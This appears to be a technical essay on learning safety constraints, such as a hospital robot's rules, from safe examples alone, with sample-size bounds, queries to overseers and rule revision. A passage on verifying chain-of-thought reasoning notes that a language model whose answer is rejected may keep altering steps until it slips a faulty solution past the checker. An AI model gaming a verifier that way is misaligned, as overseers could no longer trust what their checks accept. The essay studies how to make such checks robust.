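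To keep its overall error within 1% in 95% of samples, the learner must permit x at most 5% of the time. In the same 95% of samples it must permit at least 98% of the ordinary cases, so it must permit an unseen ordinary case at least about 93% of the time. But the learner can't distinguish an unseen ordinary case from x, because both are randomly picked points on the circle that don't appear in the sample. It therefore permits them at the same rate, which can't meet both requirements. A larger sample doesn't help, since N can be as large as we like.

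Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis reach the same conclusion with a different proof in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025). They show that a learner that could learn half-spaces (half-planes in any number of dimensions) from safe examples alone could also learn regions with k flat sides from ordinary labelled examples. Learning those regions takes a number of examples that grows without limit as k grows. The proof holds even when the learner knows that at least a certain share of all cases are safe.

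The circle is a worst case. If safe trips are spread evenly over a convex region, the hull of a large sample fills most of it. The hospital can also avoid the problem by fixing the slope beforehand, for example from the robot manufacturer's braking tests. The strip argument works for any side whose direction is known, so learning a region with k such sides takes (k/ε) × ln(k/δ) safe examples, or 300 for a single line of known slope.

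| Class | VC dimension | One-centred star number | Safe examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane, slope known | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| One limit on each of four measurements | 4 | 4 | 1,753 |
| Box in four measurements | 8 | 8 | 4,061 |
| 200 candidate rules | up to 200 | up to 200 | 14,163 |
| Half-plane, slope unknown | 3 | infinite | no number |

### When the learner must return a member of the class

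The hospital may not be able to install the set the learner returns. Suppose the robot's firmware offers two presets, one that permits corridors and lifts and one that permits corridors and ramps. The log contains only corridor trips. The closure is "corridors only", which is not a preset, and each preset also permits a kind of trip that the log gives no evidence is safe. More corridor trips would not help. Ben-David and colleagues use a class of this form to show that some classes are learnable by improper learners but not by proper ones. This gap does not arise when the learner has both kinds of label, because a proper learner can then learn every class of finite VC dimension.

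Their main result, from June 2026, is that a proper learner can handle a class exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and a property they call uniform exterior separability. The property requires that for every fraction η above zero, there is a list length M that works for every possible sample. M works for a sample if the class has M members that all permit every example in the sample, and at most a fraction η of them permit any given case outside the closure. The learner then picks one of these M members at random.

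Suppose each preset permits the corridors and one of infinitely many numbered doors, and the log again shows only corridors. A learner that chooses by a fixed rule might always permit door 17. In a hospital where door 17 is unsafe and accounts for half of all cases, that learner is wrong half the time, whatever the sample size. A learner that picks at random from 8,000 doors permits any particular unsafe door with probability at most 1/8,000. On average, it falsely permits at most 0.0125% of cases, so the chance that it falsely permits more than 0.5% of cases is at most 2.5%. That uses half of the 1% tolerance and half of the 5% failure probability, leaving the other halves for false refusals.

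The learner needs very little randomness. Thirteen coin tosses are enough to pick one of 8,192 doors. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of tosses grows logarithmically with 1/(εδ) and roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. The number of safe examples stays of the same order as in ordinary learning.

For a safety constraint, this guarantee is much weaker than the closure's. The installed preset permits a door that nobody has checked, and the 1/8,000 figure applies only before the choice is made. Anyone who later learns which door it is could send the robot there.

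The random choice also requires an unlimited supply of presets. In a finite class, there are only finitely many kinds of case, distinguished by which members permit them. If η is small enough, some member of the list must permit no kind outside the closure, and that member is the closure itself. So a finite class is properly learnable, at every tolerance, only if it contains the closure of every sample. Real firmware has finitely many presets, so the hospital would do better to ask the supplier for a "corridors only" preset.

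#### Why fitting the examples can fail

In ordinary learning, any method that fits the labels works once the sample is large enough. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can fail with safe examples alone, even for a class that some deterministic proper learner can learn. In the hospital example, suppose each preset permits lift A only, lift B only, or both lifts and one numbered door. If the log shows both lifts and no door, only presets of the last kind fit it, so a learner that has to fit the log must also permit a door.

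Suppose exactly one of the n trips in a log used lift A. A fitting learner that makes no random choices always returns the same door for that log. In a hospital where one in n safe trips uses lift A, suppose also that half of all cases are unsafe ones at that door. A log with exactly one lift A trip then occurs with probability at least one quarter, and whenever it does, the learner gets half of all cases wrong.

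The learner that succeeds sometimes refuses a case it has seen to be safe. If lift A appears in no more than √n of the trips, the learner returns "lift B only", which wrongly refuses few trips because lift A is seldom used. If lift B is the rare one, it returns "lift A only". If both lifts are common and no numbered door appears in the log, it uses the number of lift A trips as the door number. The randomness comes from the log itself, since this count varies from sample to sample, so no particular door is likely to come up. At 1% and 5%, the proof requires more than 10¹⁸ examples, so the method is impractical. The example also refutes a conjecture of Natarajan's. He had shown that a proper learner that makes no false permissions needs an intersection-closed class, and he expected the same to hold when a few false permissions are allowed.

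*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* argues that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not settle which classes proper learners can learn without making random choices. There may therefore be no complete answer to this question.

Ben-David and colleagues also consider stable learners, which never change their output when they receive further examples that the output already permits. They prove that a proper learner can be stable only if the class contains the closure of every sample. Without stability, another uneventful trip that the hospital's installed constraints already permit could change those constraints and force a new safety review.

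### When the true safe set is not in the class

The closure never permits anything unsafe only if the true safe set belongs to the class and every example labelled safe is safe. Suppose the hospital learns a box, but the true speed limit falls steadily from 1.2 metres per second with no load to zero at 40 kilograms. Fast trips with a light load are safe, and so are slow trips with a heavy one. The tightest box around these examples also permits fast trips with a heavy load, which are unsafe.

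More safe examples make this worse, because the box grows towards the full rectangle of speeds up to 1.2 and loads up to 40, and half of that rectangle is unsafe. The same happens in Version B when the committee has forgotten a rule. At first, some of the false rules may block the dangerous cases by accident, but safe examples gradually eliminate those rules, and the robot can then do what the missing rule would have forbidden. A pilot with few examples can therefore look safer than the later system with more.

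Safe examples alone can't show that the assumed form of the constraint is wrong, because any collection of safe cases fits inside some box, and any collection of safe trips is consistent with some subset of the rules. An unsafe example inside the closure, the smallest set of the assumed form that contains every safe example, would expose the mistake. A hospital with too few unsafe cases to learn from therefore still has a reason to keep them and check the learned constraints against them.

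A richer class is more likely to contain the true safe set, but it also requires more examples, possibly without limit. If the hospital replaces boxes with half-planes, the new class may contain the true safe set while the closure excludes nearly every safe trip. Fixing a few slopes in advance is a reasonable compromise when someone can justify them on physical grounds.

### Learning to check reasoning from correct proofs

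*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses the closure to check language models' written step-by-step reasoning. Each case is a problem with a chain of steps, which a verifier accepts or rejects. The learner receives random problems, each with one randomly chosen correct solution, and no faulty solutions. It returns a verifier that accepts a solution only if every verifier in the class that fits the examples accepts it.

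If the class contains a correct verifier, the learned verifier never accepts a faulty solution to any problem. An ordinary PAC guarantee would be much less useful here, because a model whose solution is rejected will usually change a step and try again, and its new attempts may look quite unlike the examples. If it tries often enough, it may find a mistake that a verifier with only a PAC guarantee misses.

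This protection can require many examples. Balcan and colleagues require the verifier to accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct solutions on all but a fraction ε of problems. For a finite class H, they show that (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε) examples are enough. This number grows linearly with the size of the class rather than with its logarithm. With 1,000 candidate verifiers and η at 10%, it is 696,143 correct solutions. If the learner had both correct and incorrect labelled solutions and needed only an ordinary PAC guarantee, 991 would be enough.

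They also prove that some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|. In their construction, the possible solutions fall into |H| groups, and each verifier rejects one group and accepts the rest. This has the same structure as the circle example, and the class has a one-centred star number of |H|. After |H|/4 examples, at least three quarters of the groups remain unseen, and one of them is faulty. A verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept something from at least a third of the unseen groups, so it accepts a faulty solution with probability at least one third.

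Intersection-closed classes need far fewer correct proofs than the general bound requires. Suppose there are 200 axioms, and each verifier allows a certain subset of them and rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside it. The learner begins by allowing no axioms and adds one whenever a correct proof uses it. This is rule elimination, with "does not use axiom 17" as a typical rule. There are 2²⁰⁰ such verifiers, but 141,625 correct proofs are enough, about a fifth of what the general bound gives for a class of only 1,000. The guarantee that the learner never accepts a faulty proof depends on the class containing a correct verifier, and it is much harder to identify such a class for proofs in ordinary prose.

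## What to add when safe examples are not enough

Some classes, such as half-planes of unknown slope, are too rich to learn from safe examples alone, and the hospital may have no unsafe examples to add. It can still ask an overseer about particular cases or use the many unlabelled cases in the robot's logs, and it may be able to borrow logs from other hospitals. Of these sources, only the overseer's answers preserve the closure's guarantee of no false permissions. Unlabelled cases limit the total error, so the robot may still permit some unsafe cases.

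| Extra information | What it costs | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer's answers | Expert time, some of it on cases that never occur | No false permissions, and at most ε of safe cases refused |
| Unlabelled cases from the same hospital | Little, if the labelled safe cases are a fair sample | Total error of at most ε |
| Unlabelled cases from elsewhere | More examples, and a known limit on how far the places differ | Total error of at most ε |
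| A record of ordinary behaviour | Freedom to act in new ways | Expected cost within a fixed multiple of the ordinary cost |

### Asking an overseer

Valiant's 1984 learner received safe examples and could also ask whether any case it chose was safe, which learning theorists call a membership query. With probability at least 1 − δ, it had to return a set that permits no unsafe case and refuses at most a share ε of the safe ones. The numbers of examples and queries could grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and d, the number of yes-or-no attributes that describe each case. This limit keeps the learner from simply asking about all 2^d possible cases.

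For four decades nobody knew which classes this learner could learn. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* answers this for finite sets of cases, without Valiant's further requirements that the learner be fast and return a member of the class. A class is learnable exactly when a short series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, can certify any collection of safe examples. The answers certify a collection when every member of the class that agrees with them also permits every example in it. For boxes, the learner needs no new questions, because at most eight examples, those with the most extreme readings, already certify the rest.

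A learner that can certify its sample returns the intersection of all members that agree with the answers. Like the closure, this intersection permits nothing unsafe. Each question concerns one of 2^d cases and has two possible answers, so up to q questions lead to at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) different sets. The counting argument for finite classes then shows that the intersection also refuses few safe cases. With 30 attributes (d = 30) and ten questions (q = 10), 23,936 safe examples are enough.

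The proof of the converse runs any successful learner on examples drawn uniformly from the collection. The record of that run certifies a fixed fraction of the collection. Repeating this on the remaining examples certifies the whole collection in a number of rounds at most proportional to d.

A learner that can ask questions can learn some classes of constraints that it could not learn from safe examples alone. Suppose a corridor has 1,024 stopping places, with a fire door at one of them. The robot may stop anywhere except at the fire door, and may carry oxygen only beyond the door. If the log contains no oxygen trips, any place where the robot has never stopped could be the fire door, so a cautious learner must refuse every such place. With an overseer, the learner can find the door in ten questions by asking whether oxygen is safe at place 512 and then repeatedly halving the remaining range.

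### Three questions that certify every example

The same paper shows that a learner can also learn the sloping speed limit if it can ask questions. Suppose the safe set is everything on one side of a line in the plane of speed and load. The learner plots its safe examples and draws the tightest polygon around them. This polygon, the closure, may exclude nearly every new safe case, so the learner needs to enlarge it without crossing the true line. It picks a corner of the polygon, extends the two edges that meet there, and closes the wedge with a third line on the far side, making a triangle that contains the whole polygon.

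For at least one corner, the triangle lies entirely within the safe set. If we slide the true line towards the polygon without changing its slope, the two first touch at such a corner. Neither edge from that corner crosses the line, so the wedge between the edges stays on the safe side however far it extends, and so does the triangle.

Although the true line is unknown, the learner can test any triangle by asking whether its three corners are safe. A straight line cannot cut off part of a triangle without cutting off a corner, so if all three corners are safe, the whole triangle is safe. Three answers are then enough to certify every example, however many there are. The learner works through the polygon's corners and returns the first triangle that passes.

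Four examples fix each triangle: the chosen corner, its two neighbours, and the example that the third line touches. A sample of m examples has at most m⁴/2 such choices, so the counting argument gives a sample size of about 3,500 safe examples at the usual tolerances. The learner asks at most three questions per corner of the polygon, which could mean 10,500 questions if every example is a corner, but the polygon around a well-spread set of trips usually has only a few dozen corners.

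Some of those questions would be very odd. If 1,000 safe examples are evenly spaced on a circle, the two edges at any corner are almost in line, so the triangle is extremely wide and at least one of its corners lies more than 600 radii from the circle's centre. A nurse might have to judge a robot travelling at hundreds of metres per second, or carrying a negative load. The guarantee of no false permissions holds only if such questions are answered correctly and the limit is still a straight line that far out.

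In d measurements, the learner builds a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which has d + 1 corners. The number of candidates can grow as fast as m^(d²+1), far too many to test one by one. But a single half-space fixes the labels of all their corners, so each answer settles many others. A procedure by Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan exploits this and brings the totals down to the order of

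(d² log d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε safe examples and d³ log³ d × log(1/(εδ)) questions.

Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% therefore requires only about 30% more questions, but at least ten times as many safe examples. The procedure makes random choices and can mislabel a corner, so it can still give a false permission, with probability at most δ. Learning the constraint takes at least on the order of d examples or questions, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for half-spaces.

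### When the learner can ask only about real cases

Half-spaces become unlearnable again when every attribute is yes-or-no. Such a half-space is a weighted checklist that adds up points for a case's attributes and permits the case if the total reaches a threshold. For every case, there is a checklist that forbids only that case. It gives a new case one point for each attribute that differs from the forbidden case, and permits any case with at least one point.

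With 30 attributes, there are about 1.07 billion cases. Suppose exactly one is unsafe and the robot meets all the others equally often. After thousands of "safe" answers, nearly every case the learner hasn't asked about could still be the unsafe one. As in the circle example, the learner can't tell the unsafe case from the safe ones it hasn't checked, so it permits both at the same rate, about 99%.

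With continuous measurements, the learner avoids this failure by asking about points between the examples. No such points exist here, because a robot either carries hot soup or does not. A low VC dimension does not help by itself, because the class of sets that refuse at most one case has VC dimension 1 and leads to the same failure.

### Adding cases that nobody has labelled

Ordinary logs are another source of examples, and they take much less work to collect. In positive-and-unlabelled learning, the learner receives labelled safe examples and an unlabelled random sample of everything the robot meets, safe or unsafe. The usual assumption is that the labelled examples are a random draw from all safe cases.

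The learner chooses the constraint in the class that permits every safe example and as few of the unlabelled cases as possible. This works in the circle example, where safe examples alone failed. A single unsafe case there makes up half of what the robot meets, and so half of the unlabelled log, but it never appears among the safe examples. The learner therefore chooses a line that excludes it.

More generally, a large enough set of safe examples ensures that every member that permits them all refuses few safe cases. The true safe set is also one of the candidates, so the chosen set permits no more of the unlabelled cases than the true one does. Apart from sampling error, this means

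share of all cases falsely permitted ≤ share of all cases falsely refused.

Limiting the false refusals therefore limits the false permissions too, and the learner doesn't have to know what share of cases is safe.

In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) study how many safe examples and how many unlabelled ones a learner needs. Liu and colleagues (2002) gave an upper bound of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε for each kind, where d is the VC dimension. This is the same order as the bound for a consistent learner trained on both labels. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε safe examples, even with an unlimited supply of unlabelled ones.

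Their lower bound for unlabelled cases depends on what they call the claw number, the largest h such that, for every size from h upwards, there is a group of cases from which the class can refuse any h and permit the rest. When h is at least 1, the learner needs at least on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε unlabelled cases. Half-planes have claw number 1, because a line can separate any one point on a circle from the others, however many there are. Boxes have claw number 0, so the bound requires no unlabelled cases for them. This is expected, because safe examples are enough to learn boxes.

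The guarantee covers only the total error, so when unsafe cases are rare, the hospital still needs a much smaller ε, and many more examples of both kinds, to limit the share of unsafe cases that get through.

#### When the safe examples are not a fair sample

The random-draw assumption fails if, for example, nurses mostly review daytime trips. Suppose night trips make up 20% of safe trips but only 2% of the labelled ones, so the ratio of their labelled share to their true share is 0.1. If no other kind of safe trip has a lower ratio, Mansouri and Ben-David's bound requires about ten times as many safe examples. In general, the number grows as 1/r, where r is the lowest such ratio, and their lower bound shows that this increase is nearly unavoidable. If nobody ever labels a certain kind of safe trip, its ratio is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

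Learning takes more cases if the labelled examples include some that this hospital never meets, such as trips from the manufacturer's test track. Even for a class of VC dimension 1 and a ratio of one half, the combined number of safe and unlabelled cases must then grow at least as the square root of the number of possible cases. That minimum is about 24,800 with 30 yes-or-no attributes and more than 800 million with 60. Mansouri and Ben-David give an algorithm for continuous measurements when a gap separates safe from unsafe cases, but the number of unlabelled cases it requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

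The guarantee can also fail when the class doesn't contain the true safe set. Suppose the robot doesn't record whether the floor is wet, and it only encounters one combination of readings, which is safe 99.5% of the time in one hospital and 0.5% of the time in another. The safe examples and the unlabelled log are then identical in the two hospitals, so any learner classifies the combination the same way in both. In one hospital that classification is wrong 99.5% of the time, while the opposite one would be wrong only 0.5% of the time.

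The learner's error can therefore be 199 times the best possible. Estimating the safe share to within 5% of its true value reduces this factor to about 1.1, but someone would have to judge a random sample of the log to make that estimate. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Choosing which cases to send for review

If experts have little time, the learner can choose which unlabelled cases the experts review. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) assumes an expert who can only confirm that a case is safe. When the learner submits a safe case, the expert confirms it with probability ω. Otherwise the expert gives no answer, which could mean that the case is unsafe or only that the expert wasn't sure.

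Suppose the learner knows what share of cases is safe. It first discards every member of the class that permits noticeably more than that share of the unlabelled log. From new cases, it submits for confirmation only those on which the remaining members disagree. When a case is confirmed safe, the learner discards the members that refuse it. It stops when the remaining members disagree on at most a share ε of all cases, and can then use any of them. If the safe share is unknown, the learner estimates it as it goes, using a kind of binary search.

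The number of requests is at most of order

ln(1/ε) × θ² × (d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how quickly disagreement grows as we include members that differ more from a given one. For all members that differ from it on at most a share r of cases, we find the share of cases on which at least two of them disagree and divide it by r. θ is the largest value this ratio can take. It is 2 for a single speed limit, but it can be infinite, which makes the bound useless.

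When θ is small, the algorithm saves considerable expert time because the number of requests grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% increases the number of requests by only a little over half. But the algorithm also uses many unlabelled cases to check how much each member permits. Even for a single speed limit, the published settings require about 5.7 billion of these cases at the usual tolerances. Practical use would depend on whether far fewer are enough. The guarantee also still covers only the total error.

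### Borrowing cases from another hospital

A new hospital may have safe examples from a supervised trial but no random log of its own. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* considers what it can do with cases from a reference distribution, such as the manufacturer's pooled logs. Let D* be the distribution of cases in the new hospital and D the reference. The paper assumes that, for every set S of cases,

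D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) × D(S)^(1/q),

where the learner knows the two constants σ (between 0 and 1) and q (at least 1). This is the smoothness assumption. It rules out cases that are common in the new hospital but almost absent from the reference, while the reference may contain any amount of material that the hospital never meets.

If half of the pooled cases follow the new hospital's distribution and the other half come from anywhere, then σ is 1/2 and q is 1, so no event can be more than twice as common in the hospital as in the reference. A larger q loosens this limit. With q = 2 and the same σ, an event that makes up one in 10,000 reference cases could make up as much as 2% of the hospital's cases.

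Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, half-planes included. The required number of safe examples and of reference cases is, up to constants and logarithms,

(VC + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q).

With ε = 0.05, σ = 1/2 and q = 1, the denominator is 0.025² = 0.000625, so the hospital needs about 1,600 examples for each unit of the numerator. For half-planes at a 5% failure probability, the numerator is 3 + 3.0, so the hospital needs about 9,600 examples of each kind. A perfect reference, with σ = 1, would reduce this to about 2,400. If σ stayed at 1/2 but q were 2, the number would rise to about 15 million.

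#### Why plain fitting fails

The rule from positive-and-unlabelled learning can fail badly with borrowed cases. Suppose 90% of the new hospital's cases are on level floors and safe, and 10% are on steep uphill ramps and unsafe. The other half of the reference comes from a hospital where the robot only goes downhill, which the new hospital's robot never does. The class contains limits on uphill slope and on downhill slope, but no combination of the two.

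The correct uphill limit permits 95% of the reference cases, which are the level floors (45%) and the downhill trips (50%). A downhill limit permits only 50%, which are the level floors and the dangerous ramps (5%). Both limits permit every safe example, so the learner chooses the downhill limit because it permits fewer reference cases. The robot is then allowed to use every dangerous ramp, and more data from the same sources would not change the choice.

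The remedy is to fit repeatedly. After the first fit, the learner keeps only the reference cases that its chosen set permits, which here are the level floors and the uphill ramps. When it fits again, the uphill limit permits fewer of the remaining cases, so the learner chooses it. The learner then permits only what every fitted set permits, which enforces both limits. It also refuses downhill trips, but this does no harm in a hospital that has none.

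If we ignore sampling error, this process must end. Suppose the cases still permitted include unsafe ones that make up more than 5% of the cases the hospital meets. By smoothness, with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, these unsafe cases make up more than 2.5% of the reference. Permitting only the true safe set would remove all of them without refusing a safe example, so the next fit must remove at least as much of the reference. Since each such round removes more than 2.5% of the reference, there can be at most 40 of them.

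The result may be an intersection of dozens of sets, which is harder to inspect than a single set and usually isn't in the class. The paper shows that no learner restricted to members of the class can succeed in this setting. Combining more sets also raises the VC dimension of the possible results, which helps explain why the tolerance appears squared in the bound when q is 1. For q = 1, the paper obtains a rate of order VC/ε if the reference also contains little that is foreign to the hospital. Whether that rate is possible without the extra assumption is an open question.

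A hospital unsure which of several logs resembles its own can pool them in equal parts. If one of four logs satisfies the assumption with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, pooling all four reduces σ to 1/8 and raises the required number of examples sixteenfold.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Taylor applies a similar inequality to a system's actions rather than to the cases it meets. In the forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor imagines a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom after studying ordinary ones. Many arrangements of atoms might pass a learned test for "burrito" and still be dangerous. Taylor proposes limiting how far the machine's choices may depart from a model of ordinary burritos, without defining the boundary between safe and unsafe ones.

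Let b be the distribution of ordinary behaviour and f the distribution from which the system picks its actions. The "bits of unnaturalness" of f are the largest value of log₂(f(x)/b(x)) over all actions x. With k bits, no action is more than 2^k times as likely as it ordinarily would be. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under f ≤ 2^k × expected cost under b.

One bit corresponds to the smoothness assumption with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, except that the designer enforces the inequality rather than assuming it. If human porters have one accident in 100,000 deliveries, a robot limited to three bits relative to their behaviour would have at most eight in 100,000. Nobody has to describe the accidents in advance, but the robot may still do something unsafe, as porters sometimes do.

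Taylor points out that most new ways of doing a job are harmless even though they are unlike the old ones, so a strict limit could paralyse the system. Taylor also notes that the limit weakens over repeated actions, because the bits add up. A hundred independent deliveries at three bits each could reach 300 bits. The eightfold bound would still hold for accidents counted one delivery at a time, but it gives no useful protection against harm that depends on the whole sequence. Taylor suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses f may be, but does not work this out in detail.

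## Refining an existing set of constraints

A committee that has drafted 200 rules usually has some idea which of them are in force. Suppose it has switched 100 on and left 100 off, and is confident that at most three of these settings are wrong. The learner then has far fewer constraint sets to tell apart. *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model* treats prior knowledge as anything that shrinks the space of functions that might be the true one. The learner needs fewer examples when that space is smaller.

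### Counting revisions

The candidates are the committee's own set and every set that differs from it in one, two or three settings. There are 1 + 200 + 19,900 + 1,313,400 = 1,333,501 of them, and the natural logarithm of this number is 14.10. The counting formula, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, gives 1,710 labelled examples, compared with 14,163 for learning the rules from scratch. AI researchers call this kind of task "theory revision", and Mooney was among the first to bound the number of random examples in terms of the number of edits.

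The committee may be too confident. If five settings are wrong, the true set is not among the 1.3 million candidates. The hospital can still trust any candidate that matches all 1,710 labels, because the counting argument shows that a candidate with an error above 1% is unlikely to do so, whether or not the true set is among the candidates. But probably no candidate will match. If even the closest one misjudges 4% of cases, the labels will almost certainly rule out every candidate, and the hospital will learn that its draft was worse than it thought.

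The hospital could then settle for the candidate with the fewest mistakes, but it would need about 356,000 examples to be sure of coming within one percentage point of the best one. Allowing five edits takes only 2,468 examples, even though it gives 2.6 billion candidates. But the hospital chose this new limit after seeing the labels, and the 5% failure probability covered only the old one.

### Making likely revisions cheaper

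The Occam bound removes the need for a limit. Before seeing any examples, the hospital gives every constraint set h a prior probability P(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set that agrees with all m examples then satisfies

error of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof is the earlier counting argument, except that each set h has its own share of the failure probability, P(h) × δ. If a set's error exceeds the bound, the probability that it matches all m examples is at most its share, and the shares add up to at most δ. The name refers to Occam's razor, which *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes as the principle that simpler hypotheses consistent with the data are more likely to be correct. For the hospital, a "simple" set is one close to the committee's draft.

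Suppose the prior gives each of the 200 settings a 1.5% probability of being wrong, independently of the others. Each correction then requires about 418 more examples, and the hospital can make as many corrections as are needed to fit the labels.

| Wrong settings | Candidates within that limit | Examples, limit fixed in advance | Examples, Occam bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 830 | 1,021 |
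| 3 | 1,333,501 | 1,710 | 1,858 |
| 5 | 2.6 billion | 2,468 | 2,695 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4,070 | 4,787 |

The committee can also say which rules it doubts. If it gives each of ten doubted rules a 20% chance of being wrong and each of the other 190 a 0.5% chance, correcting three doubted rules takes 1,034 examples, while correcting three trusted ones takes 2,206. Misplaced doubts slow learning but don't invalidate the guarantee, provided the committee wrote them down before it saw the labels. *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* describes a revision program that uses the same kind of information. An expert, or a default setting, gives each part of the rule set a probability of being correct, and the program looks for the most probable revision. The paper's experiments test whether well-chosen probabilities from an expert make revision faster and more accurate.

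#### When several revisions fit

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the Occam bound to a learner that assigns weights to many constraint sets. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) presents them as a continuous version of the union bound, which adds up the separate probabilities of failure. McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds, and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that many later versions follow from a bound by Seeger.

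The learner starts with the prior P and, after seeing the labels, chooses a second distribution Q over constraint sets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over all h of Q(h) × ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

It is zero when Q equals P, and it equals ln(1/P(h)) when Q puts all its weight on one set h. Let ê be the average error on the sample of a set drawn from Q, and e its average true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

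ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The left side measures the gap between the two error rates. If every set that Q uses agrees with the sample, ê is zero and the inequality implies that e is at most the right side.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to all 1,333,501 candidates, and 1,000 of them agree with every label. Spreading Q evenly over those 1,000 gives a divergence of ln(1,333.5), or 7.20, about half the 14.10 for a single candidate. 1,453 examples are then enough, but the 1% error limit applies to a robot that picks one of the 1,000 sets at random for each decision. A majority vote among the sets would avoid the randomness, but its error could be as high as 2%. Most hospitals would probably prefer to label another 257 cases and install a single set.

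### Loosening and tightening

The counts so far assume that the learner sees both safe and unsafe cases, which correct different mistakes. A refused case that turns out to be safe lets the learner switch off the rules that case breaks, but it never justifies switching a rule on.

Tightening the constraints requires an unsafe case that the current rules permit, or an answer from someone who knows. Even then, the correction is less clear than when loosening them. If the unsafe case breaks six of the rules that are off, at least one of the six must be true, but 63 combinations are possible. A cautious learner switches on all six, then removes the false ones as safe trips break them.

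Knowing that at most three settings are wrong therefore saves fewer examples when the hospital has only safe ones. Any of the 100 rules that are switched off might be one of the three mistakes, so a cautious learner must start by enforcing all 100. The counting argument gives 8,434 safe examples, about 60% of the 14,163 needed without a draft. The saving comes almost entirely from the rules that the committee switched on.

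### Asking about disputed cases

As in the review of unlabelled logs, a label is useful only when the remaining candidates would classify the case differently, and it is most useful when they split evenly.

The halving algorithm uses this when cases arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner finds out the right answer after each decision. It decides each case by a majority vote of the surviving candidates. Whenever the majority is wrong, it eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. That limit is 200 mistakes for the full list and 20 for the committee's 1,333,501 candidates, with no assumption about the distribution of cases. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, covers such mistake bounds alongside PAC learning.

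However, all 20 mistakes could be false permissions. A robot that moves only when every surviving candidate rule permits the move makes no false permissions and at most 103 false refusals, because each false refusal eliminates a false rule and at most 103 of the rules can be false. For a delivery robot, 103 needless refusals are probably better than 20 mistakes that could each injure someone.

If an overseer answers questions, the learner can also choose which cases to ask about. Suppose exactly one of the 100 rules that are off should be on. The learner first asks about a case that breaks 50 of them and none of the rules that are already on. Repeated halving, as in the search for the fire door, finds the missing rule in seven questions. But the nurse has to judge a robot that breaks 50 rules at once, which may be hard to imagine.

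This trick fails for a rule that is wrongly in force. If only one of the rules in force is false, a case that breaks two of them is still unsafe because at least one of the two is true. The learner must therefore test the rules one by one, which takes up to 100 questions. The hospital can find such a rule with less effort during ordinary work, when the robot refuses a trip and a nurse reports that the trip was safe. It should therefore use its overseer's time to find missing rules and rely on complaints to find excessive ones.

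*Theory Revision with Queries* formalises this kind of exchange. The learner can ask about single cases, or submit a whole rule set and receive a case that the rules get wrong. The paper calls a method efficient if the number of queries is polynomial in the number of edits needed, but only polylogarithmic in the number of variables and the size of the initial rules. It gives efficient methods for several forms of rule, mostly when the only edits are deletions.

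#### Constraint acquisition

Constraint programming has a practical version of the same task. A user states the rules of a problem, such as a staff rota, and software finds a solution that satisfies them. In constraint acquisition, the software learns the rules by questioning the user. The general procedure in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) starts with an initial set of constraints and adds to it by showing the user complete examples.

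*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) explains how QuAcq, a widely used method, responds to each answer. After a "yes", QuAcq discards every candidate constraint that the example violates. After a "no", it asks partial queries, which mention only some of the example's details, until it finds a violated constraint. If a nurse rejects a case in which the robot carries hot soup at walking pace in an occupied lift at night, QuAcq might next ask about hot soup in an occupied lift, leaving speed and time open. If the nurse rejects that too, the rule concerns only the soup and the lift. The number of partial queries grows with the logarithm of the number of details.

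*Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) reports that the number of questions can grow exponentially without partial queries and is typically large even with them. GrowAcq reduces the number by starting with a few variables and adding more over time. The older Matchmaker agent required a user who rejected an example to name a constraint it violated. The hospital could do the same, since a nurse who calls a case unsafe can often say why, and that reason immediately narrows the 63 possible combinations.

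### Revising again and again

A hospital that keeps its robot for years will revise the rules many times. If each of 20 revisions has an independent 5% chance of failing its guarantee, the chance that at least one fails is 64%.

Small permitted losses also add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens the others by no more than a set margin. With a margin of half a percentage point, ten approved updates could each improve specificity slightly but together lower sensitivity by five points. In simulations, this "bio-creep" occurred regularly under simple policies that tested every update at the same fixed level. Policies that controlled errors over the whole sequence reduced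 it without blocking many good updates.

To keep the total failure probability at δ over an unlimited series, the hospital can allow the kth revision

δ / (k(k + 1)).

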